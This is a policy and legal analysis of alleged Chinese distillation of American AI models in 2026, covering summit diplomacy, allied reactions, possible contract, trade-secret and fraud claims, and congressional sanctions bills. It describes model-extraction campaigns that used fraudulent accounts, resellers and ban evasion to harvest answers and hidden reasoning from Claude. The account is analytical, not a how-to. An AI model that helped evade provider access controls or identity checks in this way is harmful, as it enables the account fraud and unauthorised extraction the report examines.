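In Shenzhen, Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Both remarks come from *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua that also covers trade, Taiwan and drugs but does not mention distillation.

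BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Xinhua's report mentions no such agreement, and BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so the claim needs better support. Trump also told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His position leaves room for bilateral talks on safety but little else.

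Neither government appears to have said publicly that Trump and Xi discussed distillation at either meeting. The two presidents may have discussed it privately, since official summaries leave out a great deal. The State Department had already complained to Beijing through diplomatic channels in April. If Trump raised the issue, Xi made no public commitment in response.

George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, gave Ng a plausible reason why the two sides would leave such subjects aside. He said that progress on farm trade is fairly easy while AI and chip controls are contentious, and that both sides may prefer to start with something that shows results. He added that a farm deal could help Trump at home after his party's midterm losses.

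When the White House issued its April memorandum, Uren suspected that it left out chip controls because Trump was about to meet Xi. Later events partly support his suspicion. Washington went through three summits without penalising any company for distillation, but it tightened the chip controls in the same week as the third.

### Allied governments and official use

No foreign agency signed the distillation advisory, although it included a request that companies cooperate with allied governments. The NSA, CISA and FBI often issue warnings jointly with foreign partners, and in August 2025 agencies from twelve other countries joined their warning about Chinese state hackers.

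By early December no allied government was publicly known to have endorsed the accusations or penalised any of the six companies for distillation. Allies may have held back for reasons other than disbelief. The companies complaining were American, the detailed evidence was not public, and businesses in allied countries benefit from cheap Chinese models. Some of the allies' response to the State Department's April cable may also be private.

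Japan's AI Safety Institute tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3 for hacking ability, so the findings could justify precautions whether or not Z.AI had distilled Claude.

Several governments had restricted DeepSeek long before the advisory. In early 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, Australia and Taiwan banned its products from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads of its app for about two months. Texas, New York and other American states banned the app from official devices. These governments were concerned about users' data going to China or the software being insecure, not about how DeepSeek had trained its models.

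Those concerns apply mainly to DeepSeek's own app and API. A ministry that downloads the open weights and runs them on its own computers sends nothing to China. A government that objected to distillation itself would have reason to avoid the downloaded version too. The State Department was asking for roughly this when it told diplomats to warn other countries about distilled models.

Singapore responded to the chip measures but not the distillation charges. After the November listings, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore did not want to be "used and abused as a conduit" around American export controls, Bot Mutiny reported. Singapore is separately investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law.

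Distillation requests may also pass through Singapore. Anthropic said that most of the accounts relaying Moonshot customers' requests appeared to be there or in Japan. Singapore can prosecute people for making false customs declarations, but it is much harder to prosecute someone for opening a Claude account in breach of Anthropic's terms, unless they also used stolen cards or a false identity.

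## Whether distillation is illegal and what Congress proposed

No federal statute specifically forbids distillation, and the three agencies accused the six companies only of breaking terms of use. Still, China's Commerce Ministry overstated the case when it said the American charges had no legal basis. A lawsuit against the companies would have to rely on laws that Congress and the courts developed for other purposes. The most promising of these laws concern how the companies allegedly got their accounts and have little to do with how they trained their models.

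### Contract and copyright

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. Anthropic would have to prove that a company accepted its terms, broke them and caused Anthropic a loss. The terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers, and Toner told senators that the American providers believed the distillation they had detected violated their contracts. If the agencies are right that StepFun used a pool of employee accounts, its own staff probably accepted the terms.

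A developer that bought access through a transfer station is harder to sue, because the reseller accepted Anthropic's terms and the developer may never have seen them. Anthropic could accuse the developer of inducing the reseller to break its contract, but would have to show that the developer knew about the terms.

The loss is also hard to measure. Distillers generally pay for the answers, so the damage is the sales that a provider loses to a stronger competitor. A court would have to decide how much of the competitor's strength came from those answers. Outside researchers have been unable to determine this for Kimi K3. Collecting the money would also be difficult because Chinese courts have only occasionally enforced American judgments. Alibaba is easier to pursue than Moonshot because it does business in the United States and its shares trade in New York.

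Copyright law could even weaken the contract claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, a company that copied public X posts in bulk. The judge held that federal law did not allow X to use its terms to create a private copyright in posts that belonged to its users. A distiller could make the same argument about a model's answers. Anthropic would reply that anyone could read the posts on X, whereas it sells a service on conditions.

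Suing for copyright infringement itself looks much less promising. The provider would have to show that it owns a copyright in the answers and that the distiller copied them. The copying would be easy to prove if the allegations are true, because a developer has to store the answers before training on them. But American copyright protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in 2025 in a case about an AI-generated picture. Nobody at Anthropic writes Claude's answers, and if anyone contributes to the wording, it is the distiller, the customer who writes the prompts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms have also long given customers whatever rights the companies have in the output.

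A provider that overcame these obstacles could still face a fair use defence. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, though he did not excuse its library of pirated copies. If Anthropic sued a Chinese developer, the developer could cite that ruling in its defence.

### Trade secrets

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't have it. To win a lawsuit, the owner must also prove that someone acquired, used or disclosed it wrongfully. Acquiring a secret through misrepresentation counts as wrongful, but reverse engineering does not.

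The false accounts that the agencies describe look like misrepresentation, but it is less clear what the trade secret would be. A model's ordinary answers are hardly secret, since the provider gives them to customers. The hidden chain of thought is a better candidate because Anthropic and OpenAI try to conceal it, and both have accused Moonshot of extracting it. Training data is another possibility. Toner suggested that distillation may let a developer recreate a competitor's training data, and that this could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means.

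One precedent helps the American companies. Compulife, a Florida company, gave free online quotes from its database of life insurance premiums. A competitor hired someone who used software to collect more than 43 million of these quotes. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that taking so many could amount to stealing the database, even though anyone could ask for a single quote. An exchange with Claude resembles one of those quotes. But Claude's weights can't be reproduced from any number of answers, the way Compulife's fixed set of figures could be from enough quotes. A distiller would argue that it had studied a product to build a competing one, as reverse engineers are allowed to do.

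A lawyer who wants the government to act writes in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* that whether extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets is a "novel question."

Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for trade-secret theft. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. He had taken more than two thousand pages of confidential material about Google's AI technology, according to Mahmood's (2026) testimony to a House committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. Unlike Ding, who worked inside the company, a distiller takes no documents that prosecutors could show a jury. Economic espionage also requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents,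 and the three agencies alleged only that Beijing was probably aware of the distillation.

### Computer fraud and wire fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, in a case about a police officer who took money to look up a number plate. He was allowed to use the database, so the Court held that his improper purpose did not make the search a crime under the Act. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid Claude account who trains a competing model on Claude's answers has probably broken only the contract.

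Someone who returns under a false name after a ban is in a weaker legal position. In 2016 a federal appeals court found that the company Power Ventures had accessed Facebook without authorisation because it continued after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. Anthropic describes networks that open a new account whenever it bans one. Just Security argued that a charge of unauthorised access may therefore fit distillation better than one of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors would still have to show that the defendant knew about the bans, which may be hard if a reseller handled the accounts.

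Wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money or property through an important lie sent electronically. The hidden locations and false identities that the agencies describe would count as such lies because Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies. Paying for the answers would not be a complete defence. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a contractor who lied to win public painting work, although he hadn't set out to cause his client a financial loss.

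The contractor, however, obtained money, while a distiller obtains answers and computing time. Prosecutors would have to persuade a court that these count as property. Their case would be easier if someone had opened the accounts with stolen cards.

Neither fraud law requires proof that anyone trained a model, so a prosecutor could set aside the dispute over how much Claude Fable 5 contributed to Kimi K3 and focus on who opened the accounts and what they told Anthropic.

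The main obstacle is that the defendants are in China, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. An indictment can still restrict where they travel. In the spring, Uren reported that Italy had extradited Xu Zewei, an alleged member of a Chinese hacking group, after police arrested him while he was on holiday in Milan. A trial would also force prosecutors to disclose evidence that the government and the companies have so far kept private.

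### Penalties that need no trial

If the ministry meant that Washington had no legal power to act, it was wrong, because the executive branch can penalise a foreign company without proving in court that the company broke a law. The Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company threatens American national security or foreign policy interests. Just Security called this a relatively low threshold and thought the distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February met it.

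Congress has also passed a law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, that requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, "significant theft" of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. In *AI Distillation Attacks: The Case for Targeted Government Intervention*, IAPS urged the government to consider using it against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. But the government would first have to decide that the companies had stolen trade secrets.

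In its follow-up memo, IAPS suggested that Congress get around that problem by declaring any company the government identifies as a distiller "deemed" to have engaged in trade-secret theft. This would make the 2022 law available, but it would assume the answer to the hardest legal question, which is whether distillation counts as trade-secret theft.

Just Security preferred a new presidential order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. An existing order on cyber-attacks might already cover distillation, but it allows only full asset freezes. A new order could start with milder measures, such as barring American cloud companies from renting computing power to distillers for training, or sanctioning individual engineers and resellers. The president would freeze a whole company's assets only if it continued distilling.

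### The bills in Congress

Members of both parties introduced bills in 2026 that dealt with distillation, though not all of them would punish it.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar (both Republicans) | publish a list of distillers and permit sanctions | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April |
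| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican); Representatives Bob Latta (Republican) and George Whitesides (Democrat) | protect AI companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate on security | introduced in both chambers on 23 July |
| BLADE Act | Senators Bill Hagerty and Tim Scott (Republicans), Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto (Democrats) | publish a list of distillers and require sanctions | sent to the Senate Banking Committee on 5 August |
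| China AI Power Report Act | Senators Jon Husted (Republican) and Mark Warner (Democrat) | require annual reports on Chinese AI | introduced in August |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Representatives Pat Harrigan (Republican) and George Whitesides (Democrat) | develop voluntary standards against distillation | announced on 22 October |

The committee voted 43 to 0 for the Huizenga bill, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The Husted and Warner bill is only partly relevant, because its annual assessment would cover chips, data centres and humanoid robots as well as illicit acquisition of intellectual property, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).

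Neither sanctions bill would make distillation a crime. Both direct the government to identify foreign distillers and the resellers who help them, and provide for penalties against those it identifies. The fines and prison terms in the bills are for people who violate the sanctions, for instance by doing business with a company whose assets the government has frozen. If Moonshot's assets were frozen, these punishments would apply to an American bank that paid the company, but not to Moonshot for having distilled Claude.

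The bills differ most in how much they leave to the administration. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, allows but does not require the president to freeze a distiller's assets, and has a committee of government departments vote on whether to add the distiller to the Entity List. The committee votes only on distillers identified after a first assessment, which the government has 180 days to complete, so it might never vote on the campaigns in the September advisory if the companies behind them stopped in time.

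The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, is much stricter. It requires the Commerce Department to add the distillers it identifies, including those in the first assessment, to the Entity List within 210 days. It also requires the president to freeze their assets. The president can waive either penalty, but must first certify to Congress that the waiver is in the national interest and explain why.

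In the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), the sponsors say the bill would "authorize" export controls and sanctions, which makes them sound more optional than they are in the bill's text. The difference matters because the administration has held back from listing DeepSeek. If it identified DeepSeek as a distiller under the BLADE Act, it could still hold back, but it would have to give Congress its reasons.

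### What members said, and whether the advisory helped

There is little sign that the advisory advanced any of these bills. Sponsors had introduced all but the AI Cyber Defense Act before September, and members of both parties already agreed with the agencies' main complaint. In April, Huizenga called distillation "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion", according to The Edge Singapore. Scott called industrial-scale distillation "unacceptable" in August. Kim said in *Senators Kim and Hagerty Lead Colleagues in Introducing Bill* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026) that the BLADE Act would help the United States keep as large a lead as possible.

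Harrigan and Whitesides announced their bill six weeks after the advisory. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, quoted both men on distillation, and neither mentioned the advisory. Harrigan feared that China was choosing to stay six to twelve months behind while American companies paid for the expensive research. He said China could distil their models for 5 to 10 per cent of the cost, then use the savings to overtake them if the American market faltered. He didn't explain where the percentage came from. Whitesides argued on safety grounds that each month China doesn't catch up is a month for building safeguards.

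Senate Democrats had a good opportunity to raise the advisory on 23 September, when Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Kim held a news conference about Trump's meeting with Xi. The Roll Call headline *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) suggests that chips were the bigger issue that day.

Congress also gave priority to chips in the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century and which members use to carry other measures into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott agreed on 3 December to attach three bills to it. They would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, require companies to track exported chips, and restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. None of the three is a distillation bill, although Scott sponsors the BLADE Act and chairs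 the committee that has it, so he was well placed to push for including that act.

The leaders had not yet released the final defence package, so it could still contain a smaller clause on distillation. In June, Latta had tried to add the antitrust protection to another House measure through an amendment (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The Huizenga bill was evidently still pending in mid-November, when the student commentary *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

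### Which distillation to forbid

The two sanctions bills use almost the same definition of a "model extraction attack". It means extracting a closed model's capabilities without permission in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The extraction must also meet at least one of three conditions:

- it gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- it uses false or unauthorised credentials;
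- it breaks terms that specifically forbid training other models on the outputs.

Because one condition is enough, a company could commit an attack without lying to anyone. For example, a start-up in Berlin could open one Claude account in its own name, pay for it and train a small model on 5,000 answers. If Anthropic's terms forbid that use, the start-up meets the third condition. The bills set no minimum number of exchanges, and they cover any foreign person who carries out an attack, including those in friendly countries.

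The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank, called the Huizenga bill "a good legislative vehicle" but thought its definition relied too heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. If Congress tied sanctions to them, Anthropic or OpenAI could change what foreigners can be sanctioned for by editing its own terms. China's Commerce Ministry had accused the agencies of endorsing American companies' unfair terms, and this definition would be a much better example of that than the advisory was.

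Critics have offered a narrower definition, which the Taiwanese report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (Yam News, 2026) describes as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of a model's capabilities. This definition would cover Moonshot, if Anthropic is right that the company used thousands of fraudulent accounts, but not the Berlin start-up.

This is the better definition because it targets the conduct that distinguishes the alleged campaigns from ordinary distillation. But it leaves a gap for purchased conversations. SenseTime allegedly bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it may have needed no accounts for that material. The House bill also handles such purchases badly, because its conditions refer to "querying" the model. The BLADE Act's sponsors wrote "extraction" instead, which might cover a buyer who never sent a request.

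Both bills would make the purpose of the requests easier to prove than it would be in court. Officials could infer it from the volume and timing of the requests, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used similar signs to identify MiniMax. Officials would not need to see the developer's training data, but an innocent customer can show the same signs.

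Supporters can point to limits in the bills that address some of the fears about ordinary development. The bills exclude training that complies with the provider's terms, which the sponsors call a "legitimate research method". They protect only closed models, so anyone could still distill DeepSeek's R1 or another open-weight model. They also apply only to foreigners, so the government could not use them to sanction an American start-up that trained on GPT's answers.

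Because of that last limit, Beijing can fairly complain of a double standard. If an American company and a foreign one broke the same clause in the same way, only the foreign one would risk having its assets frozen. A supporter could defend treating Chinese companies differently because OpenAI can sue an American company and collect damages, which it probably couldn't do in China. That defense doesn't cover the company in Berlin, since OpenAI can also sue in German courts.

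Researchers have more reason to worry, because the bills exempt only distillation that the provider's terms allow or that the provider has otherwise permitted. Few people object when academics distil commercial models, but a university laboratory in Toronto whose work Anthropic tolerates without having permitted it would have no protection if the company or the government later objected. According to Yam News, critics therefore want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

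The sanctions could also hurt American companies that use Chinese models. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged building a product on one of Moonshot's open models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models*. A freeze on Moonshot's assets would prevent Anysphere from paying Moonshot for a licence or support.

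Supporters' strongest argument for sanctions is that distillation helps Chinese developers get around the chip controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, calls this a loophole. In another article, the Center for Data Innovation doubted that sanctions would deter state-backed developers, who might treat them as a cost of doing business.

According to Yam News, the critics also propose that the government publish a summary of its evidence against each company on the list of distillers. As drafted, the bills require an unclassified report to Congress, but officials may put details in a classified annex and cannot publish a provider's confidential information without its permission. A company could therefore be listed because of account records that nobody outside Anthropic and the government had seen. As with the advisory, the public would be largely unable to check the accusation, but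 the listed company could also lose its American assets.

The AI Cyber Defense Act is more cautious. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's technical standards body, to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that is normal among open-model developers. The standards would be voluntary, so a poor definition would do less damage than one in a sanctions law.

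### The legal shield

The antitrust bill depends less on an exact definition of distillation because it wouldn't punish anyone for it. The bill would let AI companies exchange information in good faith if their only purpose was to prevent, investigate or reduce a security risk, including distillation by foreign adversaries. This would allow the cooperation that the agencies recommended in September. In an article on antitrust uncertainty, Just Security argued that advanced capabilities spread to adversaries faster when companies can't act together.

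Companies could also agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, after giving written notice. This goes well beyond distillation and is likely to be more controversial, since agreements between competitors to hold back a product normally raise antitrust concerns. The attorney general could ask a court to stop companies that abuse the protection, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

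It is less clear how much protection companies would get. Schiff's announcement calls the protection an exemption, but the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) calls it an "affirmative defense". A company with an affirmative defence can still be sued and has to prove that it met the conditions, so cautious lawyers might still advise against sharing much.

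Google endorsed the bill. Schiff's announcement does not list Anthropic or OpenAI as endorsers, although Anthropic had asked Washington in June to clarify the antitrust rules.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Broadband Breakfast that finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests was like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", and that sharing information could help. Sharing could also spread mistakes. If Anthropic wrongly identified a customer as a distiller and passed the name on, the customer might lose access to Claude, GPT and Gemini at once. The bill's supporters have talked a lot about preventing price-fixing, but that customer would need a way to see and correct what the companies had shared.
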